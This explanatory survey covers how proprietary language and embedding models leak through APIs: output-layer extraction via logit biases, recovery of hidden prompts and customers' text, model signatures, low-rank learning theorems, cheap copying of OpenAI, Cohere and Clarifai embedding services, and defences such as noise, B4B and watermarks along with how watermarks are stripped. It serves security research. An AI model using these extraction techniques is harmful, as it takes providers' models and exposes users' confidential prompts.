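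The geometry supports OpenAI's decision to quadruple the list to 20 scores while closing a leak. Those scores give a caller only 20 equations for the thousands of unknown numbers in h, and they reveal little about the subspace. According to a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs, which Fedzechkina and colleagues cite, the limit to d dimensions doesn't noticeably restrict what the top few logits can be.

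The change made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. As long as a caller can apply biases, the model's choice of token still reveals something about the hidden scores, even if the service returns no log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues put the difference in cost at roughly a factor of ten. Finlayson and colleagues add that much of the cost is incurred only once. After someone has mapped a model's subspace, about d scores from any new reply determine the rest, and they can share the map.

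Removing biases altogether would stop the leak, but it would also prevent their harmless uses. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses. They also tried misleading the caller by widening the output layer of GPT-2 Small after training and feeding the extra columns random noise, too weak to affect its predictions much. This made the model appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Finlayson and colleagues consider a more thorough remedy, a model design whose outputs aren't confined to a small subspace, but the provider would have to train a new model. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found that rounding during the addition of a bias can reveal even the constant shared by all the logits, which can't be recovered from probabilities. They propose subtracting the largest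 logit from every logit before adding any bias.

### How much of the model this is

The method cannot recover any earlier layer. It works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication, but the earlier layers contain non-linear steps, and just one is enough to make the method fail. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this. A caller who has W̃ can turn a hidden state into scores but lacks the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state, and those layers hold nearly all of a language model's abilities.

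For a large model the output layer is also a small part of the whole:

| Model | Vocabulary | Hidden dimension | Numbers in the output layer | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 50,304 | 512 | 26 million | 37% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 151,936 | 1,024 | 156 million | 26% |
| Olmo 3 8B | 100,352 | 4,096 | 411 million | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1,051 million | 1.5% |
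| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |

The share shrinks because doubling d doubles the size of the output layer but roughly quadruples the size of each earlier layer, and larger models usually have more layers. The last two models have the same hidden dimension and differ mainly in vocabulary. Companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest closed models, but if these have more than 70 billion parameters, their output layers probably hold about 1% of the total or less. The caller doesn't fully recover even that layer, because the d² numbers in G remain unknown, which is 67 million numbers for Llama 3 70B.

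Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing this layer, and Finlayson and colleagues didn't think the hidden dimension would help a competitor improve its own model. The full scores collected along the way would be more useful to a distiller, since a student can train on them, but collecting them in bulk took far too many calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that full scores for a single position of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo took 20,000 to 133,000 calls, or 800 once the subspace was known. Chi and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, averaging about 330 tokens each. At 800 calls per position, full scores for those answers would take more than 50 billion calls, even under the conditions before OpenAI's change. Students came close to full distillation with only 16 or 20 scores per position, so hardly anyone would have a reason to collect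 the full scores.

### Prompts and pictures in the scores

The last hidden state also contains information about the prompt, and companies often put instructions in a chatbot's prompt that users aren't supposed to see. Earlier researchers had trained a model to guess hidden prompts from all V log-probabilities at one position. Nazir and colleagues reduced the V numbers at each position to about d, which made it practical to use many positions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would reduce 100,277 numbers to about 4,600.

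With one position, the compact version did at least about as well as the full list on most measures, as expected if the reduction loses no information. Using more positions produced the large gains. The team recovered 60% of a set of programming prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only the model's text. Exact recovery was lower in other tests, at 13% on a set of prompts about helpfulness and harm and 22% on the programming prompts with Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough post-training makes prompts harder to recover from its outputs. All of these tests used open models, whose log-probabilities are free to obtain.

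The same geometry helps explain the Apple study from the first section, in which classifiers recovered facts about a picture from the logits behind a one-word answer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h, so every additional logit is another measurement of h, and d independent logits would determine it completely. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested sets of two to several hundred logits from three models, using both computer-generated scenes and ordinary photographs.

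They also compared the final logits with estimates from the tuned lens, a technique that uses the hidden state at each layer to estimate what the model's final scores would be if it stopped there. Only someone with the weights can compute these estimates. When the comparison used the same quantity of numbers from each source, the two revealed similar amounts about the object in the question, but the final logits generally revealed less about the background. The team concludes that final logits are almost as vulnerable to snooping as the model's internals. This seems right for the object in the question, but too strong for the rest of the image.

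### Identifying a model by its outputs

Different models have different output layers, and two d-dimensional subspaces of a 100,000-dimensional space overlap very little. A complete set of scores therefore identifies the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues checked this in 2024 with successive training checkpoints of Pythia 70M, and each output lay only in the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it. A customer could use this to monitor a provider. If the scores change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace also changes, the provider has changed the output layer.

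Someone who has mapped the subspace can also invent scores that lie in it, so this evidence is easy to forge. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a stricter property. Almost all current models normalise the last hidden state, which fixes its length before a learned rescaling. The five-token example ignored this step. If all its hidden states had length 1, they would lie on a circle, and W would stretch that circle into an ellipse. The scores of tokens A and C, for instance, would always satisfy

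z_A² + (z_C/2 − z_A)² = 1

In a real model the ellipse has d dimensions. The team tested outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss, after moving each model's scores into the other models' subspaces so that the subspace alone wouldn't reveal which model produced them. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

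Forging this signature requires finding the ellipse, which takes about d²/2 complete replies. At OpenAI's prices of September 2025, the team estimated that these would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Computing the ellipse from the replies then takes time that grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. The team recovered the ellipse of a model with 1 million parameters and d = 64. Extrapolating from tests with d no larger than 256, they estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, but they warn against taking the figure literally. Finding the ellipse would also reveal the output layer more precisely, leaving only a rotation unknown, which is described by about half as many numbers as G.

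The ellipse test needs scores for a large part of the vocabulary, and providers have become more reluctant to return any. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of the tokens is enough, without the scores. Five tokens can appear in 120 different orders, but the example model can produce only 20 of them, whatever its hidden state. With a real vocabulary, a model can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and each model has its own set. The researchers took 100 complete rankings from Pythia 70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

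Short lists are less distinctive, especially between closely related models. In one test, it took the first 2,481 tokens of a ranking from Olmo 3 8B to rule out the model's post-trained version. Long lists bring back the original problem because complete rankings approximately reveal the output layer, even without the probabilities that earlier work had assumed were necessary. Finlayson and colleagues report that a list can be long enough to identify a model but too short to expose the layer. The approximate copy is too coarse to reproduce the model's set of rankings, and they prove that constructing a matrix that does reproduce it is NP-hard. When they tried this for a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns, they could rarely fit more than 50 rankings. The matrices that fit 48 rankings failed on all 2,000 others they tested.

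These signatures could help a company whose weights have leaked. If someone posts files that supposedly contain a closed model, a handful of rankings from the official service would show whether the files are genuine. But any change to the weights changes the signature, so a thief could remove it with a little further training. A student distilled from the model's answers doesn't have the signature, because it has its own output layer.

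## Learning a whole model from its probabilities: the low-rank results

The attacks on OpenAI's models stopped at the output layer because the earlier layers aren't linear. In late 2025 three theorists avoided this problem by ignoring the layers and treating a language model only as a source of probabilities for text. They found a simple pattern in those probabilities that extends over many tokens, and proved that a caller with access to all the probabilities could use it to copy a model's behaviour. The proof requires the pattern to be far more exact than it was in their measurements.

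### A matrix of prompts and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, imagine a matrix with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible continuation. A continuation is a stretch of text plus one more token. The entry is the log-probability that the model gives this last token after everything before it, minus the average log-probability of the whole vocabulary at that point. One row therefore contains everything the model might write after one prompt. A tiny, invented corner of such a matrix might look like this:

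| Prompt | "to add" + "salt" | "to add" + "evidence" | "that the" + "oven" | "that the" + "court" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef told us | 6.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| The judge told us | 0.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| The cookery judge told us | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

No row is an exact mixture of the other two, so the rank is three. But half of the first row plus half of the second gives 3.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, which is within 0.1 of the third row in every entry. The matrix is therefore very close to one of rank two, which is what "approximately low rank" means. A model has logit rank d if no matrix of this kind has a rank above d, whatever prompts and continuations are chosen.

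Low rank lets a caller predict entries without querying them. Suppose the caller knows the first two rows but only the "salt" and "evidence" entries of the third. The mixture that fits those two entries is 0.52 times the chef row plus 0.48 times the judge row. This mixture gives 1.1 for "oven" and 1.9 for "court", close to the true values of 1.1 and 2.0.

The output layer confines the scores at a single position to a small subspace, but that doesn't explain low rank across whole continuations. In an extreme case, a model's next-token scores could always be a multiple of one fixed list, with a different multiple for every text. Suppose each text is split into a prompt and a continuation, and the multiples are arranged in a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each continuation. The rows need not be related to each other, so the grid's rank could be as high as the number of prompts.

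### How closely real models fit

Golowich and colleagues tested five open models: OLMo 1B and 7B, Llama 1B, Gemma 1B and Mamba 1.4B, which isn't a transformer. They cut snippets of Wikipedia, scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages into prompts and continuations. The largest matrices covered about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with 50 possible next tokens for each continuation, or roughly five billion entries.

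The i-th singular value of each matrix fell roughly as i^−α, and for most of the matrices α was slightly above one half (0.536 for OLMo 7B). If α is above one half, any given accuracy can be reached with a fixed rank, however large the matrix gets, whereas below one half the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. That size grows exponentially with prompt length, because the number of possible prompts does.

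An untrained copy of OLMo 1B had an exponent of 0.374, so the pattern comes from training and not just from the network's design. It appears early, since the KL divergence between OLMo 1B and its low-rank approximation dropped sharply near the start of pre-training, then rose slowly.

Nobody can compute the full matrix, so the claim about it is an extrapolation. Its main support is that the curves barely changed when the researchers used only a sixteenth of the entries. Still, the exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above one half. According to an appendix, the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, which would weaken the claim, but the smaller matrices it mentions have lower exponents, which contradicts that trend.

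The choice of 50 tokens may also make the result look better than it is. For each stretch of text, the researchers used the 50 tokens most likely to follow it without the prompt. "Oven" is probably not among the 50 most likely words after "that the", so the main test could miss tokens that a prompt about cooking makes likely. The researchers repeated some measurements with 200 tokens, and with 50 random ones, and got similar results, which is reassuring.

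Accuracy improves slowly with rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) measured the average error in the entries for OLMo 2 1B at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell approximately as d^−0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank.

### Answering one prompt through other prompts

The October paper also used the pattern to generate text, with a procedure called Lingen that works like the cookery example on a much larger scale. The researchers took 40,000 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts and 10,000 as continuations, then fitted a mixture of the 40,000 prompts' rows to match the row of a new target prompt as closely as possible. To write a reply, Lingen appends the text written so far to each of the 40,000 prompts, gets OLMo 1B's logits for all of them, mixes those logits in the fitted proportions and draws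 the next token.

They tried this on 50 targets and generated five 15-token continuations for each. One target, the beginning of an article about an Oklahoma radio station, ended with "The station is", and Lingen continued with "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP". When they fitted the mixture only to the logits for the first new token, the text usually started well and then became incoherent, which is good evidence that the pattern over longer continuations matters. Lingen also had a lower KL divergence from OLMo 1B's predictions than did OLMo 1B restricted to the last five tokens or an earlier training checkpoint of the model.

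In a harder version, the researchers shuffled the tokens across all the prompts, and separately across all the continuations, turning both into nonsense. Lingen's divergence from the model rose but stayed below every baseline's. This time its output described the radio station as "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". The mixture still produced text on that topic, although none of the 40,000 prompts was about radio stations in any readable sense.

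Golowich and colleagues describe this as generating a reply by querying the model only on unrelated prompts, which is true only of the writing stage. To fit the mixture, they had to query the target prompt followed by the various continuations, and anyone who can do that could simply ask for the reply. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the mixture, because relationships between prompts carry over between models to a considerable extent, but they left this for future work. Until someone tries it, their suggestion that the method might get around filters on harmful prompts is speculative.

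Generating text this way also takes 40,000 queries per new token, or 600,000 for a 15-token continuation. The matrix used for the mixture has 400 million pairs of prompt and continuation, although the same matrix works for many targets.

### What the theorem promises

Lingen still needs the teacher for every token. The learning theorems are about producing a copy that doesn't.

The low-rank results assume that the caller can submit any text and get back the logits for the entire vocabulary. Samples alone aren't enough, even for very simple models. For example, a model might write 100 random bits and then a final bit that is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones, with occasional errors. This model has a logit rank of only 2, because all that matters about the bits so far is whether the number of ones in the subset is odd or even. Yet cryptographers assume that no efficient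 method can find the secret subset from samples. With queries, the caller can find it easily by changing one bit at a time and checking whether the prediction for the final bit flips.

The October paper proves the result for models with an exact logit rank of d. Such a model is equivalent to a very simple machine, a version of a 2017 design known as an input-switched affine network. The machine's memory is a vector x of d numbers. At each step it computes logits by multiplying x by a matrix B, draws a token, and updates its memory by multiplying x by another matrix, A, which depends on the token drawn:

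logits = B x, then x becomes A x

There are no attention layers and no non-linear steps apart from the softmax. The algorithm learns a machine of this kind from the queries.

No real model has an exact low rank, so the December paper extends the result to models that are close to low rank on average. If the low-rank approximation is close enough, an algorithm can use full-logit queries to build a text generator whose probabilities for texts of T tokens are within a chosen total variation distance ε of the model's. The algorithm succeeds with high probability and runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows as a fixed power of the text length, the rank, the vocabulary size and 1/ε. Listing every possible text would take exponential time, because doubling the length squares the number of texts.

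The model learned in the December paper stores, for each position in the text, a set of reference prompts, a set of test continuations and the teacher's logits for combinations of them. It is not a neural network, and it does not copy the teacher's weights. To choose a token, it solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find a weighted mix of the reference prompts that stands in for the text so far. It then mixes their stored logits and samples a token from the result. The mixing weights must stay between −2 and 2, because a simpler method that updates the mixture one token at a time can let them grow exponentially.

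The algorithm builds its set of test continuations from its own errors. It starts with one continuation per position, builds mixtures that are correct on those continuations, and tests them on new text from the teacher. If a mixture fails on a new continuation, the algorithm adds that continuation to the set and starts again. Each failure adds a direction that the earlier tests didn't cover, and a model of rank d has only about d of these at each position, so the restarts stop after roughly T times d rounds, ignoring logarithms.

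Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced sentences such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The output is readable, which is impressive for a copy assembled from stored logits, but the teacher is tiny by today's standards.

### From the theorem to a commercial model

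Polynomial time can still be hopelessly slow. Without its logarithmic factors, the December paper's bound on the number of queries is

T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴

For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an ε of 0.1, the theorem's bound is 10⁶² queries. The proof seems to need the vocabulary size V only to the first power, which would reduce the bound to 10⁴⁷. Bounds like this are usually very pessimistic, and the algorithm might need far fewer queries in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Ordinary distillation has no guarantee of this kind, yet Chi and colleagues trained useful students on 200,000 answers.

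The required fit is a bigger problem. For the guarantee to mean anything, the average error of the low-rank approximation has to be below roughly

ε⁹ / (T³¹ d^9.5 V⁴)

With the same numbers, this is about 10⁻¹¹⁹, far beyond the precision of any computer that runs a language model. A higher rank doesn't help, because doubling d lowers the measured error by about 7% but the permitted error by a factor of more than 700. If the measured trend continues, no rank will satisfy the condition for OLMo 2 1B.

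Golowich and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem, yet they call their result the first learning guarantee for distributions that "plausibly capture modern language models". That claim is fair as a comparison with earlier theory, which covered hidden Markov models and single attention layers, but it's too generous for the models they measured, because the theorem doesn't apply to those models.

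Nie and colleagues object that most commercial services don't return the full probabilities that the theorems assume, and a reply with only the top K probabilities doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Today, someone who can get full logits for any text is usually running an open model and can copy its files instead.

The December paper also considers weaker access, where the caller sees only sampled tokens. The caller can estimate the logits by asking for the next token many times, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits. If the logits range from −10 to 10 around their average and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the estimate for one position takes around 50 trillion samples, not counting the extra samples needed for accuracy. Raising the temperature to 10 shrinks the range to −1 to 1 and reduces the 50 trillion to less than a million,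 although the caller then has to estimate the logits ten times as precisely. A provider can block this by capping the temperature or by drawing only from the most likely tokens.

As of December 2025, it was an open question whether an efficient algorithm could learn the model using only samples at ordinary temperatures. The secret-subset example doesn't rule out such an algorithm, because the caller would still choose the text that the model continues. But a sufficiently accurate algorithm would also solve what appears to be an open problem in learning theory about a class of yes-or-no functions, so a quick answer seems unlikely.

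A 2026 finding about the shape of the hidden scores looks at first as if it might help a caller with a top-K list. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports that if the tokens are sorted by logit, the logit of the token in place r is close to

μ − α log r

over the upper part of the list, where μ and α are two numbers fitted for each context (this α has nothing to do with the earlier exponent). The paper uses K exact logits and this formula to approximate the rest of the distribution. A caller with 20 scores might use it to guess how large the 21st or the 500th logit is. But the formula gives a score for each place in the order, not for each token, and the theorem needs to know which token has which score.

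## Embedding services: copying a model from its vectors

A chat service can return only text, but an embedding service has to return a vector that comes from inside the model. The model typically averages the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens in a text, or takes the state of just one token, and scales the result to length 1. Customers receive every number in that vector.

Customers use the vectors mostly for search. A customer has the service turn each document into a vector and stores the results. When someone types a query, the service turns that into a vector too, and the customer's software looks for the documents whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

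A single vector can hold enough information to reconstruct a short text exactly. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports exact reconstruction of 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, all 60 to 80 characters long, from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This recovers a customer's text, not the provider's model, but vectors that carry this much information are also good training data.

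### Matching the teacher's vectors

The distiller sends texts to the service, stores the vector that comes back for each one, and trains a student to produce the same vectors. Each text needs only one query, however many times the student goes over it. If t is the teacher's vector and s the student's, the loss is usually the cosine distance, 1 − cos(t, s), or the squared error, ‖t − s‖². When both vectors have length 1, these amount to the same thing:

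‖t − s‖² = 2 − 2 cos(t, s)

For example, if the teacher returns (0.6, 0.8) and the student (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the squared error 0.08.

Distilling from embeddings avoids the tokenizer problem that complicates distillation from probabilities. The teacher gives one vector for the whole text, so the student can use a different tokenizer, and the loss doesn't involve either model's vocabulary. Only the lengths of the vectors have to match. If the student produces 768 numbers and the teacher 3,072, the distiller adds a linear layer that expands the student's output to 3,072 and trains it along with the rest of the student.

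*Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which distils a 480-million-parameter model, compares similarity scores instead of coordinates. The teacher and student each score the same candidate documents against a query, and a softmax turns each set of scores into probabilities. Training the student lowers the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

### The copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models

In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the best embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere then sold, text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0. Their student models started from the 110-million and 340-million-parameter versions of BERT, an older open language model. The training text came from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and Bing search queries, which gave them 8.7 million pairs of text and vector. They estimate that OpenAI's vectors cost $88 and Cohere's $68,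 and that renting a GPU to train the larger student model cost another $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, measure how well a model ranks the first ten search results. BEIR is a benchmark, used here with 17 collections on subjects from medicine to finance.

| Who embeds the queries and documents | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's service | 71.1 | 52.8 |
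| Smaller copy of Cohere's model | 71.4 | 45.9 |
| Larger copy of Cohere's model | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| Larger copy for queries, Cohere for documents | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI's service | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Smaller copy of OpenAI's model | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Larger copy of OpenAI's model | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Larger copy for queries, OpenAI for documents | 69.1 | 47.4 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that its method can replicate the services' retrieval effectiveness holds for text like the training text, but not for BEIR, where the larger copies kept about 89% of their teachers' average score. The gaps were wider on some collections. The copy of Cohere's model scored 70.7 on a fact-checking collection, compared with 89.0 for the original, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 40.0 on financial questions, compared with 54.7.

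Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's. The smaller student scored 67.5 on MS MARCO after training on 100,000 pairs from Cohere's model, but only 64.9 after training on 400,000 pairs from OpenAI's. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model started out as a version of BERT, because its published tokenizer is the type BERT uses. They advise providers to start from a model that outsiders can't guess. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, since OpenAI's vectors are also three times as long as Cohere's, which alone might make them harder to match. Cohere had also published its vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR, so a distiller could have gotten much of the training data for free.

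A student can learn from both services at once. The researchers joined each text's two vectors end to end and trained the larger BERT to reproduce the combined vector. This copy averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for the copies trained on a single service. The services scored 59.1 and 60.2.

### Closer copies with broader training text

There seems to be no published repeat of this experiment on a newer commercial service. The most useful later evidence comes from authorised distillation. In *LEAF*, a study from the database company MongoDB, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained a 23-million-parameter student only on vectors from Arctic-embed, an open model with 109 million parameters. The student scored 53.9 on the retrieval benchmark BEIR, 96% of its teacher's 56.1. Training took at most 100 hours on one GPU.

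Part of the improvement over the 89% probably comes from the training text, which included news, general web pages, definitions and several kinds of questions, about 6.5 million texts in all. Tamber and colleagues expected more varied text to help. But Arctic-embed may simply be easier to copy than a commercial model of unknown size.

The average distance between the student's vector and the teacher's was still about 0.3, which for vectors of length 1 means an angle of about 17 degrees. Search can still work despite this gap because it depends only on which documents come out closest. A model of the same size that learned from the teacher's own training data in the ordinary way scored 50.9, lower than the small student. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that a small model finds it easier to imitate a good arrangement of texts than to work one out. Adding losses that use the teacher's internal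 values didn't improve the student.

An older result suggests that copying a model can take relatively few queries. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) needed as few as one query for every 40 of the teacher's training examples. But according to Tamber and colleagues, that work assumed the distiller knew the teacher's design and training data.

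### What the copy is good for

Someone who copies an embedding service can use the copy for search without paying fees or sending private queries to anyone. But open models offer the same advantages. When Tamber and colleagues did their experiment, an open model built on the smaller BERT already scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's service and 55.0 for Cohere's. Someone who only wanted good search would have done better to download that model than to copy either service.

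An unrelated open model can't work with vectors that the service has already produced. Different models turn the same text into different vectors, so a customer who switches normally has to embed every document again. A copy avoids this. With Cohere's vectors for the documents and the larger copy's for the queries, the BEIR score was 51.9, less than a point below the service's own. Someone could also misuse this compatibility by testing passages on the copy until they rank highly, then expecting them to rank highly in a search engine that uses the original.

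The copy can't generate text, because the vectors it learned from contain nothing about the next token. Some companies build embedding models from large generative ones, but the copy still learns only how the finished embedding model arranges texts. A laboratory that wants a rival's skill at coding or mathematics can't get it from the rival's embedding service.

### StolenEncoder and the image services

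The method worked on images first. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, copied an image-embedding service from the company Clarifai with 5,000 queries, which cost $16. They then trained four classifiers on the copy's vectors, for digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Each was at least 95% as accurate as the same classifier trained on Clarifai's vectors. Using Clarifai's service to train and test the four classifiers cost $931.60.

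They kept the number of queries low by reusing each reply. A good image encoder gives nearly the same vector to a picture and to a mirrored or grey version of it, so the student trains on altered versions of each picture with the original's vector as the target. In a test with a smaller teacher and 2,500 queries, this raised accuracy on traffic signs from 51.5% to 79.2%. Using the teacher's own vectors for the altered pictures gave 79.1%, but would require 252,500 queries.

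The vectors for these images varied in length, so the choice of loss mattered. Squared error and cosine distance are equivalent only for vectors of length 1, and a student trained on cosine distance never learns the length of the teacher's vectors. In one comparison, such a student scored 59.1%, while a student trained on ordinary distance scored 74.6%.

The 95% makes the copying look more impressive than it was, because the four tasks don't need a very good encoder. In the test with 2,500 queries, the teacher scored 80.7% on traffic signs, but an encoder trained on the same 2,500 pictures without querying the teacher scored 71.4%. So the teacher's vectors added about eight points to what the student could have learned from the pictures alone.

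### Noise and rounding

A provider can't withhold the vector, but it can return a less accurate one. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested this by altering the vectors for everyone, then comparing a customer who builds a traffic-sign classifier on the altered vectors with a distiller who trains a copy on them:

| What the service returns | Customer's accuracy | Distiller's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate vectors | 75.0% | 74.6% |
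| Every number rounded to one decimal place | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| The 50 largest of 512 numbers, the rest set to zero | 67.9% | 72.7% |
| The 10 largest | 48.7% | 63.4% |
| Strong noise designed to spoil the copy | 48.3% | 53.4% |

Rounding the vectors lowered the customer's score by almost nine points but did not lower the distiller's. This is probably because the student learns from thousands of vectors, so many of the rounding errors cancel out, and the finished copy then returns unrounded vectors. The customer has to use each rounded vector as it is.

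Designed noise did better in one case with a different teacher, where a moderate amount lowered the distiller's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1% without hurting the customer. But the researchers assumed that the provider knew the distiller's exact training settings, which a real provider wouldn't. Sha, He and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* that keeping only the largest numbers hindered copying most but also seriously damaged the service. *BESA* (2025) reports training good copies despite several such defences.

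*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) adds noise only for customers who behave like distillers. Someone who sorts pictures of clothes gets vectors from one small part of the space, while someone copying the whole model needs vectors from all over it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and counts how many each customer has reached. The noise grows exponentially with that count. By the paper's formula, its standard deviation is about 0.0002 for a customer who has reached 30% of the buckets, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the researchers' classifiers already did no better than guessing.

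B4B cost honest customers less than one percentage point of accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, it cut the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries from 65.2% to 35.7%, and that of a copy made with 100,000 from 68.1% to 12.0%, so extra queries made the copy worse under B4B. It also scrambles the vectors differently for each account, which makes it hard to combine vectors from several accounts. Copies made through two to six accounts scored between 27% and 40%.

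These results are much better than those for fixed noise, but Dubiński and colleagues tested only image encoders, with customers who each had one narrow task. A company that builds a search engine for the whole web would reach as many buckets as a distiller does. The scrambling could also cause trouble for search, which depends on the angles between vectors. Shuffling the numbers in every vector preserves those angles, but some of the paper's other transformations don't.

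### Watermarks

A watermark may help a provider prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. In EmbMarker, the provider chooses a secret vector and a list of moderately common trigger words. The more trigger words a text contains, the more of the secret vector the service mixes into its reply. With an original vector of (1, 0), a secret vector of (0, 1) and a mix of 80% to 20%, the customer receives (0.97, 0.24) after rescaling. A student trained on such replies learns to produce vectors that are shifted towards the secret one too. The provider can then send texts full of trigger words to the suspected copy and check whether the vectors it returns are closer to the secret one than those for ordinary texts.

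The watermark barely affects honest customers. In tests by Shetty, Teng and colleagues (*WARDEN*, 2024), it lowered accuracy on film reviews from 93.4% to 93.1%. But the same researchers could remove most of the watermark from the vectors before training. This lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points, and the provider's test no longer gave strong evidence of copying. Their own scheme, WARDEN, uses several secret vectors and treats finding any one of them as proof. It withstood their removal method, but *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (2024) reports that a stronger version of the method removes WARDEN's watermarks too.

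Researchers have since proposed other designs, including *RegionMarker* (2025). *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) lists three requirements for such a design: the vectors must stay useful, the watermark must survive attempts to remove it, and the test must rarely flag a model that wasn't copied. Even a watermark that met all three would work only if the provider could query the copy, which it can't do when a company keeps the copy for internal search.

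## Open or stolen weights: training on hidden states

An embedding service returns one vector for a whole text, but anyone who has a model's files can read a vector for every token at every layer. They can then train a student to reproduce both these hidden states and the teacher's probabilities. In the most careful recent comparison, adding hidden states made almost no difference, although they show how the teacher arrived at its output and so ought to produce a better student. The weights themselves seem to be much more useful to a distiller.

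### Matching one layer to another

Training pulls the student's vector for each token towards the teacher's vector for the same token, so the two models have to split the text into the same tokens. The student usually has fewer layers, so the distiller has to choose which teacher layer each student layer follows. These teacher layers are often evenly spaced, so a three-layer student would follow the 4th, 8th and 12th layers of a 12-layer teacher. *TinyBERT* (2019), an early compressed version of BERT, also matched the vectors that enter the first layer.

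The vectors often differ in length too. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, write the general loss as

L_hid = Σᵢ dist(Aᵢ sᵢ, tᵢ)

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the student's and teacher's hidden states for the i-th pair of layers. Aᵢ is the projection, a matrix that turns the student's vector into one as long as the teacher's. It learns along with the student, and the distiller discards it after training. The full loss is KL(p ‖ q) + λ L_hid, where λ sets the weight of the hidden states.

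Suppose the teacher's hidden state for some token is t = (2, 1, 2) and the student's is s = (1, 2). Let the projection keep the student's two numbers and add their sum as a third:

A s = (1, 2, 3)

The squared error is (1 − 2)² + (2 − 1)² + (3 − 2)² = 3. The gradient with respect to the student's state is 2Aᵀ(A s − t) = (0, 4), so training lowers the state's second number. A step of 0.1 times the gradient changes the state to (1, 1.6) and the error to 1.72. With this projection the error can't fall below 0.33, because the third number in the projected state always equals the sum of the first two, and this isn't true of the teacher's state. Training can change the projection, but the same matrix has to work for every token, so a student with shorter vectors can't match all the variation in the teacher's.

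The cosine loss for the original vectors is

1 − (1×2 + 2×1 + 3×2) / (√14 × 3) = 0.11

If the student's state were (2, 4), the squared error would rise from 3 to 25 while the cosine loss stayed at 0.11, because cosine ignores length. This matters in practice because hidden states can grow a lot from layer to layer, as Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) found for Gemma 3 in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*. The mean squared magnitude was about 300,000 in the middle of their teacher and about 100,000 in a finished small Gemma. They therefore scaled the teacher's and student's vectors to length 1 before taking the squared error.

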